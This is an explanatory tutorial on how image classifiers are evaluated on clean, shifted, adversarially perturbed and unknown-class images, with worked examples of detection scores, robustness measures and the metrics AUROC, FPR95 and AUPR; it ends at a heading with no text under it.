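# Evaluating image classifiers on in-distribution, out-of-distribution and open-set data

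## What kinds of image is a classifier tested on, and what counts as an error?

An image classifier is a program that labels a picture with one category from a fixed list. Developers build one by training a neural network on labelled examples. CIFAR-10, a common research dataset, has 50,000 small photographs for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes that include airplanes, dogs and trucks. A classifier's accuracy is the share of test photographs it labels correctly.

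That procedure covers only pictures that resemble the training pictures. Spratling (2023) complained in *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers* that most past machine-learning research tested only on such pictures. In use, a classifier also receives pictures of dogs that are out of focus, dogs whose pixels someone has altered to make the program fail, and raccoons, which are not on its list of names. The right response differs between a raccoon and a blurred dog, so an evaluation has to define what counts as an error for each kind of picture.

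### From logits to a label or a rejection

For every image, a classifier with K known classes (the classes its developers trained it to name) computes K numbers called logits. A logit can take any value, and a higher one means stronger evidence for its class. The softmax function converts the logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{e^{f_1} + \dots + e^{f_K}}$$

A classifier trained to recognise cats, dogs and trucks might give an image logits of 4, 2 and 0 for those classes. The exponentials of the logits are 54.6, 7.4 and 1.0. Dividing each by their sum, 63.0, gives probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, so the classifier predicts "cat".

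This classifier's probabilities for cat, dog and truck always add up to 1, which leaves no probability for "none of these", so it has to choose one of the three even when shown a raccoon. *Toward an Efficient Multi-class Classification in an Open Universe* (Dhifli and Diallo, 2016) gives the example of a virologist analysing the genome of a virus new to science. A classifier limited to known types will assign the virus to one of them, and the virologist will miss the discovery. Open-set classification, as the paper defines it, also allows the answer "unknown".

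To use that extra answer, a system needs a confidence score $S(x)$ and a threshold $\lambda$. The score should be high when a user can trust the classifier's answer for image $x$. If $S(x) \ge \lambda$, the system accepts the image and outputs the most probable label. Otherwise, it rejects the image and may pass it to a person.

The standard baseline score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the largest of the K probabilities, which is 0.867 in the example. The maximum logit is the largest number before the softmax, here 4. The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials, here log 63.0 = 4.14. (Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, defined energy with a minus sign in front and then thresholded the negative energy, which comes to the same thing.)

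The maximum logit and the energy score keep information that MSP discards. Adding 10 to all three logits leaves every probability unchanged but raises both of these scores by 10. Liu and colleagues described a network trained on CIFAR-10 that gave a CIFAR-10 test photograph an MSP of 1.0 and a picture from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, an MSP of 0.99. The energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11, which are much easier to tell apart. In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) argued for the maximum logit because, with hundreds of classes, several look alike and share the probability between them, so a familiar object can have a low MSP.

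None of these scores is the probability that the label is right. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits, and the average MSP was 91%. A score is useful only if it tends to be higher for answers that should be trusted, and the evaluator has to choose the threshold. Spratling sets it so that the system accepts 95% of the clean test images that the classifier labels correctly, then applies the same threshold to every other kind of image.

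### The kinds of test image

Clean images show known classes and come from the same source as the training images. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, these are the photographs in the official test set. The system should accept them and label them correctly.

Shifted images also show known classes, but their appearance has changed, for example through blur, lighting, viewpoint or artistic style. Researchers either collect such images or make them by applying noise, blur or artificial weather to clean ones. The label does not change. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for detecting unknown classes, that a blurry dog is still a dog. To some extent, the correct response depends on the system's purpose. Spratling gives the example of a phone with a smashed screen. A classifier should call it a phone even if there were no broken phones in its training data, whereas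 a system that inspects products for defects should flag it as defective.

Adversarially perturbed images are known-class images that someone has altered on purpose. Their true labels stay the same. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described small, deliberately worst-case alterations that make a classifier give a confident wrong answer. In the best-known example, a classifier labels a panda as a gibbon after a change too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store. *Adversarial examples* can also have visible alterations. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out that they are defined by the intention to cause a mistake.

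Unknown-class images show objects outside the training classes, and the system should reject them. Researchers call them "near" if they resemble the known classes and "far" if they do not. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, photographs of apples and bottles are near, and handwritten digits, surface textures and landscapes are far. In *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, near datasets differ from the training data only in the kind of object, while far datasets also differ in style.

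That rule is hard to apply to the ImageNet dataset, because its usual version has 1,000 very diverse classes and almost any new object resembles one of them. Zhang and colleagues instead sorted the unknown-class datasets for ImageNet by how well existing detectors performed on them. "Far" on ImageNet therefore means something close to "easy to detect", so detectors should be expected to score better on the far group.

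Unrecognisable images show no object. Spratling makes them in four ways: by shuffling all the pixels of a clean image, by scrambling the phase of its spatial frequencies (which destroys outlines but keeps the overall mix of fine and coarse detail), by drawing random blobs, and by choosing every pixel at random. An attacker can also search for fooling images, which are meaningless patterns that a classifier labels with high confidence. A classifier should reject unrecognisable images, as it should images of unknown classes.

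### Two meanings of "out-of-distribution"

Researchers use the term out-of-distribution (OOD) both for shifted images and for unknown-class images. They usually separate the two meanings by how the probability distribution over images X and labels Y changes between training and test. Under covariate shift, P(X) changes, but P(Y | X), the rule that connects an image to its label, stays the same. Under semantic shift, the labels change, so P(Y) differs. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) still uses these definitions and adds that either shift can be near or far.

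A good classifier should still give the right label under covariate shift (OOD generalisation), but decline to give one under semantic shift (OOD detection). A report of good "OOD performance" can mean either. Two test sets for document classifiers avoid this confusion, and *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes them as addressing separate problems. RVL-CDIP-N holds 1,002 documents that belong to the sixteen known categories but come from a different source, while RVL-CDIP-O is for documents outside those categories.

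In practice the shifts often occur together. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) note in their survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, that a change in P(Y) brings a change in P(X), because a new kind of object also looks new. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, define semantic shift more strictly, with P(X) held fixed, though real photographs of new animals can hardly meet that condition. They object to a common test that asks an ImageNet classifier to reject pictures from Places, a dataset of scenes. Both the objects and the style of the pictures differ, so a good score does not show which difference the detector picked up.

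Another difficulty with the word "distribution" is that nobody can say exactly where one ends. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in steps. Their network labelled 93.7% of the originals correctly, 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. Accuracy falls steadily, and no step stands out as the one at which the images leave the training distribution. A detector that rejected every image brightened by a factor of 2 would mostly discard correct answers.

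Guérin and colleagues also cite other researchers' finding that even ordinary test images lie outside the region of image space that the training images enclose. Taken literally, this finding means that only the training images are indisputably in-distribution. Unknown classes are easier to identify, since a dinosaur is plainly not among the ten CIFAR-10 labels. But someone has to decide whether an image of a dog brightened almost to white still counts as a dog.

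Zhang and colleagues found no formal definition of out-of-distribution (OOD) data in earlier work, so they proposed one. Under their definition, a distribution is OOD if nearly all of its probability lies in regions where the training distribution has practically none, as with images of cars for a classifier trained on animals. This is precise, but applying it to a brightened photo of a dog would require knowing the probability distribution of natural photographs, which nobody knows. Guérin and colleagues suggest a cruder test that anyone can run, which calls a set of images OOD when a classifier's accuracy on it drops below a level chosen in advance. The label then applies to the whole set for that particular classifier, not to individual images.

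Users can reasonably decide some of what counts as an error. Yang and colleagues mention high-risk medical classifiers, whose operators may want them to classify only images just like the training images and reject any that are shifted.

### Where the two test traditions began

Systems that can refuse to answer are older than deep learning, and evaluations of face recognition already used an operating threshold that a match had to reach. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues formalized the problem in 2013 in *Toward Open Set Recognition*. They objected that nearly all experiments in computer vision were "closed set", with every test class present in training, and asked for tests in which "unknown" is always a valid answer. Their example was a classifier that separates dogs from birds and frogs with a single flat boundary. It labels everything on the dog side as a dog, including a raccoon that lies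 far from any dog in the training data. They called this danger open space risk and defined it as the fraction of the space labelled as a known class that lies far from the known examples.

They also proposed a measure of how open a test is:

$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times \text{training classes}}{\text{testing classes} + \text{target classes}}}$$

Target classes are those the system has to identify. If a classifier is trained on six of the ten handwritten digits, has those six as its target classes, and is tested on all ten, its openness is 1 − √(12/16), or about 13%. A closed test has an openness of 0.

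The second tradition began with Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2017 conference paper. They tested whether MSP could predict which images a trained classifier would mislabel, and whether it could detect images from a different distribution than the training data. On CIFAR-10, the mislabelled test images had an average MSP of 80%, so a high MSP did not guarantee a correct label. But a correctly labelled image had a higher MSP than a mislabelled one about 93% of the time. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the paper with coining "out-of-distribution detection" and found that its baseline was still not easy to beat.

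The survey *Learning and the Unknown* identifies a weakness in using a single score for both questions: "uncertain is not unknown". A classifier trained on cats and dogs may give the two classes similar scores for a photo of a dog, yet give "cat" a high score for a photo of a raccoon, which belongs to neither class.

According to Yang and colleagues, open-set researchers usually split one dataset by class, for instance training on six digits and holding back the other four. OOD-detection researchers usually take the unknown images from a second dataset, such as SVHN for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Using a second dataset generally also changes the style of the pictures, which stays roughly constant when one dataset is split. In both cases the system has to label known classes and reject unknown ones.

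### The possible outcomes

Once a threshold is set, every test image has one of five outcomes. The last two columns show how each outcome counts under plain accuracy, which depends only on labels, and under known/unknown detection, which depends only on whether the image is accepted or rejected.

| Image and decision | What happened | Plain accuracy | Known/unknown detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, accepted, label right | Correct answer | Correct | Correct |
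| Known, accepted, label wrong | Undetected error | Error | Correct |
| Known, rejected | No answer given | Ignores the rejection | Error |
| Unknown, accepted | Undetected error | Not scored | Error |
| Unknown, rejected | Correct rejection | Not scored | Correct |

Accuracy cannot score unknown images because it compares the classifier's label with the true one, which is not on the list of possible labels. Every label therefore counts as wrong, even if the system rejects the image. The usual metrics for detectors do not measure whether labels are correct. AUROC, for example, only compares the confidence scores of known and unknown images. Spratling points out that a system could do very well on these metrics by rejecting every unknown class and giving random labels to everything else.

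Reporting clean accuracy beside the detector's score is of limited help, because evaluators normally measure that accuracy with no images rejected, while the system people would use rejects some. Researchers also disagree about the third row. Some count it as a success when a system rejects a known image that it would have mislabelled.

The following invented results for ten images, six known and four unknown, are small enough to check any metric by hand.

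| Image | Class | Confidence score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known | 0.95 | Right |
| 2 | Known | 0.90 | Right |
| 3 | Unknown | 0.85 | Wrong |
| 4 | Known | 0.80 | Wrong |
| 5 | Known | 0.70 | Right |
| 6 | Unknown | 0.65 | Wrong |
| 7 | Known | 0.60 | Right |
| 8 | Unknown | 0.50 | Wrong |
| 9 | Known | 0.40 | Wrong |
| 10 | Unknown | 0.30 | Wrong |

The classifier labels four of the six known images correctly, so its plain accuracy is 4/6, or about 67%.

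## How are errors on known classes measured when the images change?

Evaluators can compute accuracy on shifted images as they do on clean ones, without letting the classifier reject any images. The robustness gap is the clean accuracy minus the shifted accuracy. A classifier that correctly labels 90% of clean images and 70% of blurred ones has a gap of 20 percentage points.

Subtracting accuracy on one test set from accuracy on another makes sense only if both sets cover the same classes. ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied scenes, shares 113 classes with ImageNet. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) therefore compares accuracy on ObjectNet with accuracy on ImageNet images from only those 113 classes.

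### Re-collected images: ImageNetV2

Accuracy can fall even when nobody means to change the images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a second ImageNet test set by repeating the steps that had produced the first. They took candidate photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period. They then showed crowd workers grids of 48 images, including some from the original ImageNet, and asked them to pick out the ones that belonged to a given class. At least ten workers saw each image. For each class, the researchers chose ten new photographs that workers had selected about as often as the originals. The resulting 10,000 photographs are known as ImageNetV2.

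Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new images. The best classifier went from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, an influential early network, from 56.5% to 44.0%. Chance cannot explain the drop, since the sampling error with 10,000 images is at most about one point. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. This is evidence against overfitting, because if the drop had come from almost ten years of tuning models on the original test images, the newest models should have gained little on the new ones.

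Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were probably slightly harder. They also made a version with the ten photographs per class that workers had picked most often. Average accuracy on that version was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set, whereas on the main version it was 11.8 points lower. The researchers had checked the labels in both. A detail of data cleaning thus changed accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the spread among all the post-AlexNet networks they tested. A robustness gap of that size can reflect how the photographs were picked as much as how good the classifier is.

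### Corrupted images: ImageNet-C

Artificial corruptions let the tester control what changes. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation images, each at five severities. The types include snow, fog, pixelation, JPEG compression, and several kinds of noise and blur.

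Some corruptions do more damage than others. Fog, for example, tends to hide an object more than a change in brightness does. To put them on a comparable scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's errors by AlexNet's. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate at severity $s$ of corruption type $c$, the corruption error is

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

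The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values. AlexNet scores 100% by construction, and lower is better. The relative version first subtracts the clean error, so it measures how much a classifier declines:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

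The two versions can disagree. Here are invented error rates for one type of corruption:

| Model | Clean error | Errors at severities 1 to 5 | Sum | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 40% | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 350 | 100% | 150/150 = 100% |
| A | 20% | 30, 40, 55, 70, 80 | 275 | 275/350 = 79% | 175/150 = 117% |
| B | 35% | 42, 50, 60, 68, 75 | 295 | 295/350 = 84% | 120/150 = 80% |

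Model A makes fewer mistakes than model B on corrupted images, so it is the better choice for labeling them. But its error rises by 35 points on average, compared with 24 for model B, because its error on clean images is much lower.

ResNet-50 had a clean error of 23.9%, against AlexNet's 43.5%. Its mCE was 76.7%, but its relative mCE was 105.0%, meaning that its error rose slightly more than AlexNet's when the images were corrupted. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet-50. Some other designs did better on both measures. ResNeXt-50, for example, had nearly the same clean error as ResNet-50 but an mCE of 68.2% and a relative mCE of 88.6%.

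Hendrycks and Dietterich say that any reference model will do, but the choice can change which classifier ranks higher. Suppose classifier X mislabels 20% of brightened images and 70% of noisy ones, while Y mislabels 30% and 55%. Y has the lower average error, 42.5% against 45%. But if the reference model's errors are 40% and 90%, dividing by them before averaging gives 64% for X and 68% for Y, so X ranks higher. The ranking changes because the division gives more weight to the corruptions that the reference model handles well.

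### Re-styled and attacked images

ImageNet-R contains renditions of ImageNet classes, such as paintings and sculptures. Researchers can also re-style existing photographs with a program, as Taori and colleagues did. Both kinds of test measure plain accuracy. The collected sets include some images of the wrong kind. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) sorted images into natural photographs and renditions, and found that at least 5% of the images in ImageNet-R were natural photographs.

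For attacked images, the measure is robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly whatever small change an attacker makes:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = P\big(f(x+\delta) = y \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon\big)$$

Here $f(x+\delta)$ is the label the classifier gives image $x$ after a change $\delta$, $y$ is the true label, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed. In one setting, Taori and colleagues let each pixel value change by at most 2/255 of its range.

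Nobody can try every possible change, so testers run an attack. The usual one, projected gradient descent, changes the pixels slightly in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. If the changed image is beyond the limit, the attack moves it back within the limit. It repeats these steps several times, and the image counts as correct only if the classifier still gives the right label at the end.

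An attack can miss a change that would have worked, so the measured figure is an upper limit on the true one. Hendrycks and Dietterich noted that new attacks often defeat new defences quickly. Robust accuracy is also a worst case, whereas the corruption error is an average over changes that ignore the classifier's weaknesses, so neither can stand in for the other. (Researchers have also tried models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for attack-resistant classifiers, on unknown classes.)

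### Effective robustness

In an example from Taori and colleagues, one classifier's accuracy falls from 80% on clean images to 75% on shifted ones, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on both test sets, but it loses 14 points while the first loses only 5. To compare them fairly, it helps to know how accurate a model is expected to be on shifted images, given its accuracy on clean ones.

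They estimated this from 78 standard ImageNet models, which developers had trained without any special attempt at robustness. A curve $\beta$ fitted to these models predicts shifted accuracy from clean accuracy, and effective robustness is whatever a classifier achieves beyond the prediction:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big)$$

The line that Recht and colleagues fitted for ImageNetV2 can serve as a simple $\beta$. It predicts that a classifier's accuracy on the new images is 1.11 times its original accuracy, minus 20.2 points. ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on the original test set, so its predicted accuracy is 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7%. Its actual accuracy was 67.0%, so its effective robustness is 0.3 points. The network lost 11.3 points, but almost any network with the same original accuracy would lose about as much. A classifier with the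 same original accuracy and 71% on ImageNetV2 would have an effective robustness of 4.3 points.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions. Resistance to artificial changes, such as noise or attacks, seldom carried over to natural changes. Only training on larger and more varied data helped with several natural changes, and it didn't do so reliably. One model trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of 1.1 points on the re-collected test sets, while another trained on the same images had −0.23.

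Positive effective robustness is not enough to recommend a classifier. On sets of near-identical video frames, models trained to resist attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but they were less accurate overall. The ResNet-50 models among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the hardest frames than a ResNet-50 with ordinary training. Taori and colleagues call this difference in accuracy relative robustness, and want a useful method to do well on both measures.

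### Accuracy on the line

Measuring effective robustness requires a stable trend to compare against. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for such trends using more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on shifted images against its accuracy on clean images, and for many shifts the points fell close to a straight line.

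The axes of these plots use a probit scale, which converts each accuracy to the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2, so the scale stretches differences near 100%. The table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Clean data | Shifted data | R² |
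|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 (same classes, different source) | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

Changing a network's size, training time or amount of training data usually changed its clean and shifted accuracy together, so it stayed on the line. For shifts of this kind, the simplest way to raise shifted accuracy was to raise clean accuracy.

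Recht and colleagues had already offered a simple model of how a line could arise. Suppose every image has a difficulty, and difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Suppose also that each classifier has a single skill level $s$, and labels an image of difficulty $\tau$ correctly with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve. Its accuracy on the whole test set is then

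$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

On the probit scale, $\Phi$ cancels out and accuracy rises in a straight line with skill. This is true of both test sets, so plotting one accuracy against the other also gives a straight line. The model was proposed only as a possible explanation, but it suggests that this relationship may fail when one number cannot describe a classifier's skill on both kinds of image.

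### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues found that clean accuracy was almost no help in choosing between models on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which the classifier has to spot tumours. The shifted images come from a hospital absent from training. Among models with 95% clean accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%.

The trend can even reverse. *Deconstructing Distributions* (2022) introduced CIFAR-10-Neg, a test set of correctly labelled images. For many standard models, a rise in CIFAR-10 accuracy from 60% to 80% went with a fall of about 20 points on CIFAR-10-Neg. The images were chosen for this effect, so the result shows that a reversal is possible but not how common it is. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney et al., 2022) compared a more varied collection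 of models and found other patterns on some existing datasets.

One cause is a spurious correlation, a clue that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes an experiment with handwritten digits whose colour usually indicated the label in training, but less often in the shifted test. Some of the training labels were also wrong. When networks fitted those wrong labels completely, the ones with higher clean accuracy had lower shifted accuracy. With correct labels, or when training stopped early, the usual upward line returned. *Accuracy on the Curve* (Liang, Mao and colleagues, 2023) reports that spurious correlations can also bend the line into a crescent.

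Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, asked whether a strong overall correlation between clean and shifted accuracy could hide such failures. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and wrote a program to search the shifted images for a subset on which better clean accuracy predicted worse shifted accuracy. The table shows the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

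| Shifted data | Images in full set | Images in largest reversed subset |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another source | 71,433 | 55,000 |
| Wildlife photographs from a new location | 6,122 | 1,500 |
| Everyday objects from another dataset | 2,656 | 800 |
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 |

For the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 on the full set and −0.60 on a subset with 77% of the images. The selected wildlife photographs tended to show animals that were partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the rest looked more like the training data.

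A search for reversed trends may find some by chance, so the researchers used one group of models to choose the images and another to test the result. Random subsets kept the upward trend, and the images that models most often got wrong showed almost no trend, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal. The extent of the reversal varied widely, though, and only a small subset of the sketches showed it. In an earlier paper, *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen and three co-authors had argued that benchmarks with a clean upward line leave out the harmful shifts they are supposed to test.

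Users who have no labels for their shifted images can still estimate accuracy on them, within limits, from how often pairs of networks give the same label. Baek and colleagues found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) that when networks' accuracy on shifted images was linearly related to their accuracy on the original images, agreement was too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. Agreement was similarly scattered when accuracy did not follow a line. On data with spurious correlations, however, Liang and colleagues found that agreement lay above accuracy, which would make the estimate too high.

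### Models trained on web images

CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021, seemed to be an exception to the usual trend. It learns from pictures and their captions on the web, and can classify a photograph by comparing it with a written description of each class, without training on ImageNet's labels. Radford, Kim and colleagues reported in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) that classifying images this way reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on naturally shifted test sets by up to 75%.

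Effective robustness seems to depend more on the training images than on the captions or the size of the dataset. Fang and colleagues found in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) that more data of the same kind raised ImageNet accuracy but not effective robustness. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that versions of CLIP trained on several large web collections had effective robustness, while versions trained on ImageNet pictures with captions had none.

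One possible reason is that web collections already contain the "shifted" images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues examined a version of LAION, a public collection of web images and captions, with about 200 million images. At least 7.9% were renditions, or about 16 million images, against at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. They then trained CLIP on 57 million natural photographs from the collection, and it did noticeably worse on paintings, sketches and other renditions. Much of CLIP's apparent ability to cope with a new style came from having seen that style in training. Its accuracy on paintings is still useful to someone who wants to label paintings, but it says less about how CLIP would handle a style it has never seen. (Web collections can also contain the classes that a tester treats as unknown.)

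ImageNet-C has the same problem, since the web contains many blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces six stranger distortions and applies them at five strengths to ImageNet photographs sorted into 16 broad classes, such as dogs, boats and chairs. The table gives the accuracy of a large vision transformer, pretrained on two billion LAION images and then trained on ImageNet, before and after extra training on these distortions. On the undistorted photographs, it scored 99.8% before the extra training and 99.2% after.

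| Distortion | What happens to the photograph | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers | Patches of other images cover parts of it | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Mosaic | Small pictures of similar colour replace its tiles | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | Bent vertical strokes redraw it | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Geometric shapes | Overlapping figures clutter it | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Glitched | Strips and colour channels shift sideways | 69.8% | 96.8% |
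| Luminance checkerboard | Brightness changes from square to square | 88.2% | 97.8% |

The "before" column averages 57%. The "after" column shows that the distorted images still contain enough information for a classifier to recognise most of them, but it does not measure robustness, because the network was trained on the test distortions.

Distortions can lower accuracy simply by being harder, so Li and colleagues also tested whether those in LAION-C are unfamiliar by comparing the statistics of image features computed by a CLIP model. On a standard distance measure, LAION-C was about 70 from LAION, while ImageNet-C was about 40 from it.

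Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, as well as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and ran a laboratory experiment with 19 people. The best models roughly matched the best person on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, and did far better on the other three distortions. So web-trained models can handle some changes that were probably absent from their training data, and familiarity doesn't fully explain their success. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may score much higher. The benchmark will also lose its value if developers train on its distortions, which Li and colleagues ask them not to do.

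### Scaling shifts by how much they impair people

A strength of 3 for blur has no natural relation to a strength of 3 for noise, and dividing by AlexNet's errors ties the comparison to one old network. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, propose using human accuracy as the common scale. They convert each person's accuracy $p$ into a logit, $\log(p/(1-p))$, and define the score of a distortion at a given strength as

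$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_d - \bar{l}_{ud}}{s_{ud}}$$

where $\bar{l}_d$ and $\bar{l}_{ud}$ are people's mean logits on distorted and undistorted images, and $s_{ud}$ is the standard deviation on undistorted images. If people average logits of 2.94 on undistorted images (95% accuracy) and 1.39 on blurred ones (80%), with a standard deviation of 0.5, then Δ is about −3.1. Any noise level that also scores −3.1 is equally hard for people.

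Xu and colleagues applied the formula to existing data on 65 combinations of distortion and strength, with four people per combination. They used statistical clustering to divide the scores into four groups, which they call reference, near, far and extreme. Here "near" and "far" describe how hard images of known classes are for people, and don't refer to unknown classes. In the extreme group, people did no better than guessing.

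Xu and colleagues compared mistakes as well as accuracy, checking whether models failed on the same images as people and chose the same wrong labels. Models trained on both images and text were the most consistently similar to people. Among models trained on images alone, convolutional networks made more human-like mistakes than vision transformers in the near group, but less human-like ones in the far group. An average over all strengths would not have shown this reversal.

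With only four people per combination, the exact position of a distortion on the scale is uncertain. Xu and colleagues recommend leaving out the extreme group because they think its images contain too little information to be recognised. This is sensible for comparing people's mistakes with a model's, but less suitable for measuring how many images a classifier can label, because a model may find usable clues in images that people cannot recognise. On LAION-C's stickers, for example, the best model was far more accurate than the best person.

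## How are errors on unknown classes measured?

Because accuracy cannot score images of unknown classes, evaluators instead check whether the confidence score separates them from images of known classes. They usually call known images "positives" and unknown images "negatives". At a threshold λ, the true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) are

$$\text{TPR}(\lambda) = \frac{\text{known images accepted}}{\text{all known images}} \qquad \text{FPR}(\lambda) = \frac{\text{unknown images accepted}}{\text{all unknown images}}$$

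A good detector, meaning a good way of computing the confidence score, allows a high TPR with a low FPR. In the earlier invented results for ten images, a threshold of 0.60 accepts images 1 to 7, which include five of the six known images and two of the four unknown ones. The TPR is therefore 83% and the FPR is 50%. Raising the threshold to 0.70 lowers the TPR to 67% and the FPR to 25%.

### AUROC

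The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold. The area under it, AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen known image scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and one that assigns scores at random has an expected AUROC of 0.5. Papers often report AUROC as a percentage.

For a small test, AUROC can be computed by counting pairs of one known and one unknown image. The ten images make 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs. Images 1 and 2 score higher than all four unknown images, images 4 and 5 higher than three, image 7 higher than two, and image 9 higher than one. The known image therefore scores higher in 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 17 pairs, so AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71.

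### FPR95

FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the TPR reaches 95%. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced the ODIN detector and used both FPR95 and AUROC to evaluate it. With six known images, a TPR of at least 95% requires accepting all six, which puts the threshold at 0.40. That threshold also accepts three of the four unknown images, so FPR95 is 75%.

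Some researchers swap the positive and negative classes. The first version of *OpenOOD* treated known images as positives, but Zhang and colleagues made unknown images the positives in version 1.5. FPR95 then means the share of known images that the system rejects when it rejects 95% of the unknown ones. In the ten-image example, rejecting all four unknown images requires a threshold above 0.85. That threshold also rejects four of the six known images, so this FPR95 is 67%. AUROC is the same under both conventions, but FPR95 values can be compared only if they use the same one.

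### AUPR

Precision is the share of accepted images that are known, and recall is another name for TPR. AUPR is the area under the curve of precision against recall. One common way to compute it is to lower the threshold to each known image's score in turn and average the precisions. For the ten images, the precisions are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4, 4/5, 5/7 and 6/9, and their average is 0.82. If unknown images are the positives, the same method gives 0.69, so papers have to state which class they treat as positive.

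AUPR also depends on the share of unknown images in the test. If the test had ten copies of each unknown image, the TPR and FPR at every threshold would stay the same, and so would AUROC. But AUPR with known images as positives would fall from 0.82 to 0.48. AUPRs from two papers are not directly comparable if their tests have different shares of unknown images.

AUROC avoids that problem, but *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that it can mislead when one kind of image is much more common than the other. Suppose a system accepts 95% of known images and 10% of unknown ones. If it receives equal numbers of each, about a tenth of the images it accepts are unknown. If unknown images are nine times as common as known ones, almost half of the images it accepts are unknown, but its AUROC is the same.

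### What the metrics leave out

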